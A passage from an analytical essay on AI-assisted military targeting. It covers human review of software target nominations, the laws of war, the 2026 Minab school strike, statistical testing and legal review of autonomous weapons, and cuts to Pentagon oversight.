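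These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. According to the +972 report, officers relied on the machine because their superiors told them to treat its output much like an order and to check little besides the target's sex. Experiments that find little automation bias are therefore only weak evidence against the report, since even a sceptical officer cannot catch many mistakes under such a policy. Kahn and colleagues themselves warn that standing procedures could make personnel rely on software more than its accuracy warrants.

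### How much time a proper review takes

Suppose software nominates 1,000 people as targets and 100 of the nominations are wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors removes 30 and leaves 70. Reviewing all 1,000 nominations takes under six hours at 20 seconds each and about 167 hours at 10 minutes each. The table is illustrative, and its catch rates are assumptions.

| Review | Total time | Wrong nominations left | Valid nominations refused | Share of approvals that are wrong |
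|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| 20 seconds each, catching 30% of errors | 5.6 hours | 70 | 0 | 7.2% |
| 20 seconds each, refusing 30% at random | 5.6 hours | 70 | 270 | 10% |
| 10 minutes each, catching 80% of errors and refusing 5% of valid targets | 167 hours | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |

The reviewer who refuses 300 nominations at random leaves an approved list no more accurate than the original. A refusal rate alone therefore does not show that a force's reviewers exercise control. The force also has to show that the refused nominations were wrong more often than the approved ones.

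Ten analysts working eight-hour shifts could finish a 167-hour review in just over two days. At the same pace of ten minutes per nomination, 50 analysts could review 37,000 nominations in about 16 days. Ten minutes is still far shorter than the process that Israeli officers described for senior commanders in earlier wars, which included cross-checking the evidence and establishing where the person lived. Even so, these figures suggest that a large army could choose to spend much more than 20 seconds on each nomination.

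A quick decision is easier to justify when the target is a rocket launcher that may drive away than when it is a person suspected of belonging to an armed group. Membership seldom changes from minute to minute, so analysts can check it days before a strike. They only need to leave facts that change quickly, such as where the person is and who else is in the building, until just before the strike.

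### Ways to strengthen the review

Explanations are the remedy with the most direct evidence, but that evidence is ambiguous. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between approval rates for human and AI recommendations. That helps if the recommendations are sound, but it could lead reviewers to approve more mistakes if they are wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research that favours designs in which people verify the output for themselves. Simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Someone reviewing phone data would learn more from seeing that the phone had changed hands last week than from a list of the features that raised the score.

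Software can easily force a delay by refusing approval for the first ten minutes, but this only gives the reviewer time. If the screen shows just a name, a score and a green button, most people will probably spend the ten minutes on something else. A better rule would require the reviewer to open the source material and record a piece of evidence that did not come from the model.

An article in The Cove, an Australian Army forum for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical officer who has 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's software has nominated, including 30 seconds for legal advice. The article proposes requiring a second person's approval for strikes above a set level of risk, and having the lawyer ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. It also proposes flagging nominations when the model has recently changed or the origin of its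 training data is unknown.

Two reviewers who each catch 30% of errors would together miss 49 of the 100 wrong nominations if they worked independently. If both see the same summary, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second may catch few that the first missed. The second reviewer should therefore have different sources and should not know what the first decided. An armed force also has to protect people who refuse to approve a nomination, for example by letting them send a disputed case to someone outside the unit that produces targets.

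An armed force could test whether any of this works by inserting nominations it knows to be wrong, much as airport security staff are occasionally shown images of fake weapons among their X-ray scans. If reviewers caught 15 out of 50, their estimated catch rate would be 30%, with a plausible range from 19% to 44%. The system would have to remove every test case automatically before it could reach a weapon. The method tests only for mistakes that somebody has thought of, so its designers should base the test cases on real errors found in earlier reviews. It still seems the most useful of these remedies, because it gives commanders a catch rate they can check instead of a promise of human judgement.

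A cap on nominations preserves the time analysts need for the other remedies. Six analysts who each work eight hours and spend ten minutes on a case can review 288 cases a day, so the software should send them no more than that. Raising the confidence cut-off is one way to stay under the cap.

Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany want limits for a different reason. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find every target. Software that finds far more targets removes that restraint even if every nomination is correct. One of their suggestions is to allow software-assisted strikes that would harm civilians only when the target is high-value, though they concede that "high-value" would be hard to define. Either kind of limit would have to bind commanders as well as analysts. B. recalled superiors shouting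 for more targets, and an analyst under that pressure could appear to keep to the cap by spending two minutes on each case and recording ten.

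## Civilian harm and the rules of war

A reviewer can follow every step of an approval procedure and still approve an unlawful attack. Machine-learned software can help with parts of the attacker's three main duties (distinction, proportionality and precautions), mostly the parts that depend on what something looks like.

### Distinction

An object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. Tanks, warships and military radars qualify by nature. A hill may qualify by its location, a bridge by its purpose if enemy troops are about to cross it, and a hotel by its use if soldiers are sleeping there. A classifier can work well for tanks and warships because their appearance is strong evidence of their status. It may recognise the hotel just as reliably, but the image does not show who is staying there. The ICRC similarly notes that a merchant ship is unlikely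 to trigger a weapon set to attack a type of submarine, whereas a weapon set to attack the utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may well strike civilians fleeing in similar trucks.

People are harder to classify than objects. Soldiers may attack a civilian who is stealing weapons from a military base to give to the enemy, but only while the theft lasts. The law forbids attacking a thief who means to sell the weapons, though both thefts look the same on camera. Surrender can also be ambiguous, since some states treat a white flag as surrender and others only as a request to talk.

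The ICRC concludes that nobody can reduce judgements about whether a person is surrendering or wounded to numbers in a target profile. This is convincing for judgements that depend on the person's motives, but probably too strong for some gestures. Engineers could train a model to recognise raised hands and hold fire, and a weapon with that model would be better than one without it. It would still miss a wounded soldier who waves incoherently or crawls towards the enemy for help. The ICRC warns that sending out many weapons that cannot recognise surrender or wounds could break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

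### Doubt and scores

Additional Protocol I requires attackers, in cases of doubt, to presume civilian status for people and for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools, houses and places of worship. A recogniser outputs a confidence score, so whoever sets the cut-off also decides how much doubt the force will accept. The law doesn't specify a percentage, but according to the ICRC, the attacker has to assess whether there are enough indicators in the particular situation to warrant an attack.

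How strong those indicators must be depends on how many civilians are nearby. Let *p* be the share of objects in the area that are valid targets and *q* the certainty that a commander demands. The evidence then has to be this many times likelier to come from a valid target than from a civilian object:

required ratio = [*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)] × [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*]

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more often it occurs with valid targets than with civilian vehicles. To be 95% certain that a vehicle is a valid target, a commander needs a ratio of about 2 in an armoured formation where 90% of the vehicles are valid targets, 19 on a road where half are, and 931 in traffic where 2% are. A detector that flags 95% of valid targets and 2% of civilian vehicles has a ratio of about 48, which is enough for the road but far too low for the traffic. In the traffic, the commander would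 also need independent evidence with a ratio of about 20, perhaps an intercepted radio message from the same vehicle.

A single cut-off score for every place cannot respect the presumption of civilian status, and neither can one that a force lowers when it runs short of targets, as an Israeli officer said happened with Lavender. The score also omits any doubt that is not about appearance. For example, a model may be right to score an object 0.99 as a bus, but that score does not show whether soldiers or evacuees are on board.

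### Proportionality

Software can help estimate the civilian harm from a strike. It can count people in a courtyard, model the blast and show that a building is fuller by day than by night. The attacker must also consider reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, however far away or late it occurs, such as deaths in a hospital that loses power. Software can estimate some of this harm if its data include which power lines supply the hospital.

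The other side of the comparison is the military advantage, which a sensor mostly cannot detect. Destroying an enemy's last working radar may make an air raid possible, while destroying an identical one the day after the raid may achieve little. Many states, including the United States and France, assess the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes with a common aim, such as several loitering munitions sent against the radars of one air-defence system. If a munition instead attacks whatever suitable vehicles it finds, the commander has to justify each possible strike separately, before knowing where any strike will occur.

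A force can often avoid this comparison. If a weapon searches only where there are no civilians and aborts whenever a possible civilian appears, there is little harm to weigh. That is a good reason for the ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to places without civilians, although the restriction would keep them out of most towns.

### Precautions

Feasible precautions are those that are practicable in the circumstances. Learned software may be most useful for taking these precautions, because it can recheck a target just before impact or compare a recent satellite image with an older one. But the ICRC does not accept that using a self-deactivation device or a sophisticated fuse is enough by itself to fulfil the duty to take precautions. It also rejects the excuse that a weapon acts too quickly for anyone to intervene. The law may require an attacker to use a slower weapon if one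 is available and would allow someone to call off the strike.

Verification has to cover the information used to select a target as well as the object being targeted. American forces apparently failed to do this in the deadliest reported strike of the 2026 war against Iran.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran (Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). They were 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, 26 of them school staff. Airwars puts the total at 157 to 168, and the higher figure comes from Iranian state media.

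The school had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guards' naval base next door, whose buildings were a lawful target, as Just Security points out. Commercial satellite images show separating walls and entrances, apparently finished by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database, so the site kept its old label as a Guard facility. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against newer imagery, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*. They seem not to have done so adequately in the rush of the first days, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

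Most of this comes from unnamed officials who described an internal Pentagon investigation to reporters. The Pentagon had not published the findings by mid-October, when The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials wanted to wait until after the elections. Members of Congress were trying to force publication through the annual defence bill. President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States was responsible.

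In the officials' account, AI did play a part in the strike. Someone entered the wrongly labelled site into Maven along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the list-making that used to take hours. The investigators also found that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

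No public evidence shows that a model misclassified the school as a barracks. According to Military Times, former military officials blamed the strike on people and outdated, human-curated data. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Maven helped identify top-priority targets across the campaign, but that does not show what it contributed to this strike. The Tomahawk was not acting as an autonomous weapon either, since people had approved the specific building.

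The most likely account is that people left a false label in a database, software helped move the site quickly onto a strike list, and some of the staff who might have checked it assumed the software had already done so. More automation might have caught the mistake. Targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that software could compare proposed targets with public maps and refer any mismatch to a person. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind targets, and a person familiar with the work says these functions have already caught some anomalies.

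### The offices meant to prevent civilian harm

After an American drone killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm. Before a strike, such a team can map where civilians are, estimate how many might be present and suggest less dangerous options. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. Staff across several teams fell by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team fell from 10 people to one.

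No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the teams in planning. Such a review was routine but not mandatory. It is uncertain whether one would have exposed the error. Hegseth also cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered in 2022. This halted its work updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that forces must not strike. Wes Bryant, who worked there from 2024, says it was already well known then that the lists were out of date, so the cuts cannot be the only reason they were.

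Central Command says it is improving its efforts to reduce civilian harm, and it held a symposium on the subject in October. The revised American targeting doctrine of April 2026 also has new material on the subject. Applying such guidance takes staff, and Senator Gallego asked Hegseth in a June letter (Senator Gallego's office, 2026) whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm while it develops, tests and fields autonomous weapons.

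### Who is legally responsible

The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A reasonable mistake about a target is therefore not a violation, even if it kills many people, but an attacker who neglects feasible checks breaks the law. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The case against the United States as a state is strong, because one of its own analysts had recorded the changes to the building.

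Individual guilt is harder to establish. In September, a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the strike was not a missed shot at the base next door. It said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The mission's findings are not binding, though courts could use the evidence. According to ABP Live's *UN Panel Flags Possible US War Crimes In Iran Strikes*, the Pentagon would not comment on the substance of the findings, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed the Human Rights Council as useless. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s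 Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

Prosecutors would have to show what particular people knew or intended. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a gross failure to verify a target can itself be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. It adds that the failure here was so obvious that the targeting staff could hardly deny that they intended such an attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. The principle is persuasive, but the public facts do not support so strong a conclusion about the staff. Someone who honestly believed that Maven had checked the data did not consciously accept that risk, however careless the belief. Trust in software can therefore weaken a criminal case against an individual without reducing the state's responsibility.

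A commander who launches an autonomous weapon might argue that the machine carried out the attack hours later. The ICRC would rule out this defence by treating every strike as an attack that began when a person activated the weapon. On that view, activating a weapon without knowing what might trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack, much like firing blind. However, some states disagree about when an attack begins, and a court might not accept the ICRC's interpretation.

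### Two limits on targets

In August 2026 the ICRC proposed two additions to the draft set of elements. The first would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. Its wording follows the ban on anti-personnel mines. Under this addition, a weapon that recognises tanks could still attack a tank with its crew inside. The second would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

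The ICRC supports the restriction with the example of a bus. A civilian bus carrying soldiers to the front is a lawful target, so a commander activates a weapon against it. The soldiers get off and the bus returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes it. The recogniser identified the bus correctly, but the commander's legal judgement no longer holds. A tank is much less likely to change status, although its crew may abandon it or surrender.

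The ICRC's main argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people is the difficulty of telling when someone is surrendering or wounded. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire the weapons. It notes that states have often protected people more strictly than objects, as when they banned anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers but not mines and lasers for use against equipment.

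Earlier drafts, including the December 2025 one, limited targets to objects that are military by nature. The drafters later removed that limit, and the July 2026 draft report contained no ban on targeting people. The ICRC did not say which states had objected. A likely reason for both omissions is that the ICRC presented the two rules as additions to existing IHL, while several governments, any of which could block consensus, wanted a text that only restated the law.

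Armed forces have a serious case against both limits. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, yet under the ban a weapon could attack a truck carrying twenty of them but not the same twenty after they climbed out. A unit defending a trench while its radio links are jammed might have to use artillery, which has a wider blast, or expose more of its own soldiers. Armed groups also own few objects that are military by nature. If autonomous weapons could not attack requisitioned pickup trucks, more fighters would travel in them, which would put civilian pickups at greater risk.

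These disadvantages are smaller than they look where a radio link works, because neither limit stops a person from choosing a particular soldier or truck and attacking with a remotely operated drone. They will grow as jamming spreads. The ban on targeting people still seems easier to defend than the limit on objects, because a force can keep watching a requisitioned truck until the moment it attacks the truck, but nobody has shown that a weapon can reliably recognise surrender in battle.

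### Whether machines could spare civilians

Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that people often kill civilians by mistake. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner they took for a descending fighter, although their own system's data correctly showed it climbing. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may fire at an approaching car because waiting could be fatal. A machine has no life to protect, so its designers can make it wait until the car's occupants open fire. It also doesn't get tired or want revenge. A small munition that recognises a launcher can replace a large bomb dropped near one. If autonomous weapons do kill fewer civilians by mistake, banning them would lead to more civilian deaths.

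This is a good argument for testing the weapons, but there is very little evidence that it holds in war. The revised American doctrine predicts that AI will improve targeting and make long-range strikes more precise, but ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* says that military AI often increases the risks to civilians. No published study seems to have compared the civilian harm from autonomous weapons with that from weapons aimed by people in similar fighting. Ship-defence guns have a good record largely because civilians are seldom in their line of fire. Most of the other evidence, including that from Minab and Gaza, concerns decision-support software.

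Precision reduces harm from misses, but not from wrongly chosen targets. In Minab, the missiles struck the building that planners had chosen, so more accurate missiles would have killed the same children.

Total harm is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm from each. If software halves the harm per strike but lets a force carry out three times as many strikes, total harm rises by half. Airwars found that the Iran campaign hit more sites in its opening days than other recent American or Israeli campaigns, including the one in Gaza, did at their start. A faster campaign might also end a war sooner and save lives, which makes the comparison harder.

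An armed force could begin to settle the question by recording who or what selected the target of each strike, what the weapon hit and which civilians it harmed, and then comparing strikes in similar places. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams would be the obvious people to do this if they still had enough staff.

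## Testing and legal review

Armed forces can find many of a weapon's faults before they field it, when a mistake is unlikely to kill anyone. Testers measure how often the weapon fails, and lawyers decide whether the state may legally use it. When a weapon recognizes targets with a machine-learned model, the lawyers depend heavily on the test results, because nobody can tell from the model's code whether it will mistake a tractor for a tank.

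### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This binds the roughly 175 parties to the Protocol, including China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel and India have not joined, but the Pentagon has conducted legal reviews of new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. These reviews are separate from the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

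Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, as one bans blinding lasers. They also ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. Approval can be conditional. For example, a lawyer might approve a munition for use at sea but not over towns. States that import a weapon have to review it too. The Protocol sets no procedure for the review, does not require anyone to publish the result, and gives no outside body the power to check it.

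A lawyer reviewing a rifle considers its accuracy and the injuries its bullets cause, but not the choice of targets, which the soldier makes. When a weapon chooses its own targets, the review has to cover part of that choice as well. Whether users can direct such a weapon at a military objective depends on how often its recogniser is wrong.

The error rate of a weapon with machine-learned targeting depends on the conditions in which it is used. A rifle is about as accurate in Norway as in Mali, but distribution shift can halve a detector's score. An approval therefore has to specify conditions, such as daylight, height, vehicle types and region, and commanders need a way to tell whether current conditions match them. Every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing, and the law does not specify an acceptable error rate. Two lawyers with the same test report could honestly disagree about whether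 one wrongful engagement in 1,000 is low enough.

### Paragraphs 37 to 39

Paragraphs 37 to 39 of the set of elements cover legal review and duties that continue throughout a weapon's life. They bind nobody yet, and according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye understands that they create no new legal obligations. In March, Stop Killer Robots had asked states to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the opening of this part of the draft, because it wanted the requirements to become the basis for legal rules. It also noted that Article 36 already makes weapons reviews a legal obligation. Article 36 binds only parties to the Protocol, so a treaty containing the same duty would add an obligation for a country such as India, which is not a party.

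The July draft called for testing in realistic and variable operational environments, according to the ICRC. It also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and paragraph 39(c) added traceability and explainability. The adopted version dropped all four properties. Human Rights Watch's list of deletions does not include legal review or testing, so both probably remain, but without the properties that the tests were supposed to establish.

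Reliability and predictability would have set different requirements for a learned recogniser. Reliability is how often it works as intended in stated conditions. Predictability is whether users can tell beforehand how it will behave, including when it will fail. A recogniser that errs 5% of the time, only in snow, is less reliable than one that errs 1% of the time at random, but it is more predictable because a commander can plan for errors in snow.

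Traceability means that investigators can reconstruct which software version, settings, sensor data and orders led to a strike. A loitering munition destroys its records on impact, and jamming may stop it from transmitting them first. The force can still record the software version and target profile before launch. Explainability means that investigators can determine why the model classified an object as it did, which is much harder. Engineers can highlight the parts of an image that most affected a score, but if the highlighted part is a turret, the highlighting does not show what the model took it for.

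The loss of traceability seems the most regrettable. Traceability requires careful record-keeping but no understanding of the model's internal workings, so the usual technical objections to explainability do not apply to it.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers show a weapon *n* protected objects and it wrongly attacks none of them. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of that clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually want to exclude any failure rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so they look for the rate at which:

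(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%, an estimate statisticians call the rule of three. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and more if any trial fails.

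| Failures observed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

Testers have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they extend the test whenever the weapon fails and stop as soon as the results look good, the bound no longer holds. A weapon also has to be much better than the standard to be likely to pass. One that fails on average once in 2,000 trials comfortably meets the standard but has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. For a weapon that fails once in 10,000 trials, the chance is 74%.

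Even a rate of one wrongful engagement per 1,000 civilian vehicles examined may be too high. If a force's munitions examine 100,000 civilian vehicles during a campaign, that rate would result in about 100 wrongful engagements.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Three thousand frames from a video of one lorry are closer to a single trial. Suppose testers visit 30 places and show the weapon 100 vehicles in each. Vehicles in the same place share light, dust and local models of truck, so the recogniser's errors tend to occur together. If *m* is the number of objects per place and ρ the correlation between results in the same place, a rough correction is:

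effective number of trials = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

With a modest ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 275 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Testing more vehicles at each place would help little, so the testers should visit more places.

The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day or night make 24 combinations. A programme that spreads 3,000 failure-free trials evenly over them has 125 in each, which puts the failure rate in any one combination below about 2.4%. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each combination would take 72,000 failure-free trials. Even those trials would not cover camouflage the enemy adopts later, such as branches tied to trucks.

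Few forces could afford this with live weapons, since 3,000 launches at an assumed $50,000 per munition would cost $150 million. Testers can run the recogniser on recorded video for far less, and on simulated scenes for almost nothing, then use a small number of flights to check that the recordings resemble what the weapon's camera sees in the air. A million simulated trials give a very precise failure rate for the simulator, but that rate may be badly wrong for the weapon if the simulator renders snow, for example, unrealistically.

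If an earlier version has already passed thousands of trials, a Bayesian analysis can count some of that record towards the retrained version and so reduce the number of new trials. How much of the record should count depends on how similarly the two versions behave, and retraining makes that uncertain.

### When a retrained weapon is a new weapon

Article 36 applies to new weapons, and lawyers generally treat a significantly modified weapon as new. Retraining a recogniser may alter millions of its parameters, but the change is harder to see than a larger warhead because the munition looks the same and keeps the same name.

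An updated system can make fewer errors overall but misclassify objects that the old version got right. Suppose the old version misclassifies 50 of 1,000 test objects and the new one misclassifies 30. If the two sets of errors do not overlap, the old version classified all 30 of those objects correctly. They might include ambulances, which the commander had learned to trust the system to recognize. Testers should therefore compare the versions object by object as well as by their totals.

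The simplest safeguard is to freeze the model, so that its numbers do not change after testing. Crews can then check a digital fingerprint of the software before launch to confirm that it is the version the lawyers approved. Freezing prevents unnoticed changes, but it also leaves known faults in place, and the world changes around a frozen model. A force needs change control, a set of rules that says which changes require new tests or a new legal review. The law does not supply one, but a sensible scheme might look like this:

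| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A corrected map display | Ordinary software checks |
| A lower confidence cut-off | Recognition tests on stored images, and legal review if wrongful nominations exceed the approved rate |
| A new camera | All recognition tests |
| Retraining on more pictures of the same vehicles | All recognition tests, with an object-by-object comparison |
| Use in a new region or season | Tests on local vehicles and scenery, and a check that the approval covers them |
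| A new class of target | A new legal review, with its own tests |

Using a weapon in a new region belongs in the table even though the software has not changed. Engineers may overlook it because it will not appear in their version records.

Field updates are difficult to review because troops may need a retrained model within days of an enemy introducing a new decoy. Reviewers could approve a range of updates beforehand, such as retraining on new pictures of vehicle types already on the list, if the new version passes a fixed set of tests the developers have never seen. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices that use machine learning plan some changes this way. Repeatedly retraining against the same secret tests would gradually fit the model to them, so testers have to keep replacing some of the images.

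Monitoring after release can expose faults that the tests missed. Suppose investigators examine 500 cases in which the weapon encountered a protected object and find that it wrongly attacked three. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, three or more failures would occur only about 1.4% of the time, which is a good reason to suspend the weapon and look for a cause. A force that records only successful hits cannot calculate this rate, because investigators also need to examine the wrongful attacks and the cases where the weapon did not fire.

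In the United Kingdom, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's concepts and doctrine centre carry out Article 36 reviews. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, adds duties that run from planning to disposal. Defence organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess ethical risks and keep evidence that the system works as intended. The directive suits learned software better than a single review before purchase because it requires assurance throughout a system's life. But it is an internal policy, and outsiders have little information about how well teams follow it.

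Many of these safeguards have to be in the purchase contract, because the right to inspect training data, test each update or keep an old version is expensive to add later. SIPRI's 2026 report on procurement examines how states are changing their buying rules to adopt military AI faster. According to UNODA's summary, it also considers how states should use those changes to meet their legal obligations and their commitments on responsible AI. Faster procurement could easily include better contract terms if someone writes them before the first order.

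### Ten American AI projects

In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a study of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. GAO chose ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Navy and Special Operations Command, and asked each about one project. The projects included automatic target recognition, but not all of them were weapons.

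The review compared projects with a 2021 memo that sets out six tenets, covering areas such as oversight, testing and monitoring. Four of ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Some projects were at an early stage, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the memo is not binding.

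EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven officials said their system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three did not know. Six offices had identified operational risks and four had not. Those four are worrying because every system that recognises targets has risks, and an office that has found none probably has not looked hard enough. Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

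Ten cases cannot show how common these gaps are, as GAO cautioned. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, with three "don't know" answers, the share of all projects with that answer could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The officials answered between June and August 2025, so some may have arranged monitoring since.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports two written responses that bear on legal review. The Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A lawyer cannot set sensible conditions on a recogniser without knowing where its training pictures came from. The Marine Corps complained that the responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, and weapons projects are the ones most likely to be classified.

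Few staff are available to help. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished in April. The department agreed to GAO's two recommendations, on staffing and on a charter for its coordinating council, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

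Independent testing has shrunk further. From May 2025, Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the department's fast acquisition routes. Its staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. An earlier GAO review found that the policies for that route mostly lacked practices that continually changing software needs, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds.

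### Ten days for a legal review

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to approve counter-drone systems faster. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to the official announcement, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer). ExecutiveGov reports that anyone who rejects a request to use such a system must sign an explanation, and that a military service may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. Officials can grant interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

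A corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that it also sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the counter-drone task force's legal adviser. The task force, which is responsible for getting these weapons into use, will therefore handle the reviews before the department's senior lawyers do.

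Ten days for legal review is more reasonable than it sounds, because many counter-drone systems are nets, jammers or guns with a narrow target profile, and the clock starts only when the lawyers have the information. If testers have already run their 3,000 trials, a lawyer can read the results in a week. The danger is that a hurried programme office will call 100 trials sufficient information, and that a lawyer who asks for more will be recorded as causing delay. The rule on material changes is also harder to apply to learned software. A supplier could describe a retrained recogniser as the same system, and its new errors would stay hidden until someone repeated the tests.

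The case for speed is serious because small drones can kill soldiers and civilians every week that a working defence sits in a warehouse, and nobody investigates those deaths as a failure of legal review. A spokesperson for the task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth has similarly argued that, for military AI in general, the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

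Whether that is right depends on the numbers. Let *L* be the lives a working weapon would save each month, *D* the months that further testing takes, *q* the chance that those tests would find a serious fault, and *H* the lives the fault would cost before anyone noticed it in the field. Ignoring other benefits of testing, the delay is worthwhile if:

*qH* > *LD*

Suppose the weapon would save two lives a month and testing takes six weeks, so three people die because of the delay. If there is a 10% chance of a fault that would kill 50 people, testing saves five lives on average and is worth the delay. If the fault would kill only 20, testing saves two lives on average and is not worth the delay. This calculation gives every life equal weight, although the people in danger from a wrongful engagement are often civilians who had no say in the decision.

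It also assumes that the weapon works, which is one of the things testing is meant to establish. Fielding a counter-drone gun early saves nobody if the gun misses drones. Speaking to Military Times, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology therefore equated responsible AI with operationally effective AI. Much of the delay in a review comes from waiting for a lawyer, or from two services testing the same weapon because neither will share its results. Hegseth's order that the services share completed reviews reduces that delay at little risk, as would hiring more testers.

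Interim approval can reduce the remaining conflict if it limits how many weapons a force fields. A fault in 20 guns around one airbase will usually do far less harm before anyone notices it than the same fault in 2,000 guns around cities, so *H* is much smaller. The guns protect the base while the trials continue, and their records add to the evidence.

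## How the United States approves autonomous weapons

Every new American weapon is supposed to go through testing and a legal review. In addition, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons, once before full development and again before troops can use them in operations. President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026. Three months after that deadline, no updated text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to how the Pentagon decides.

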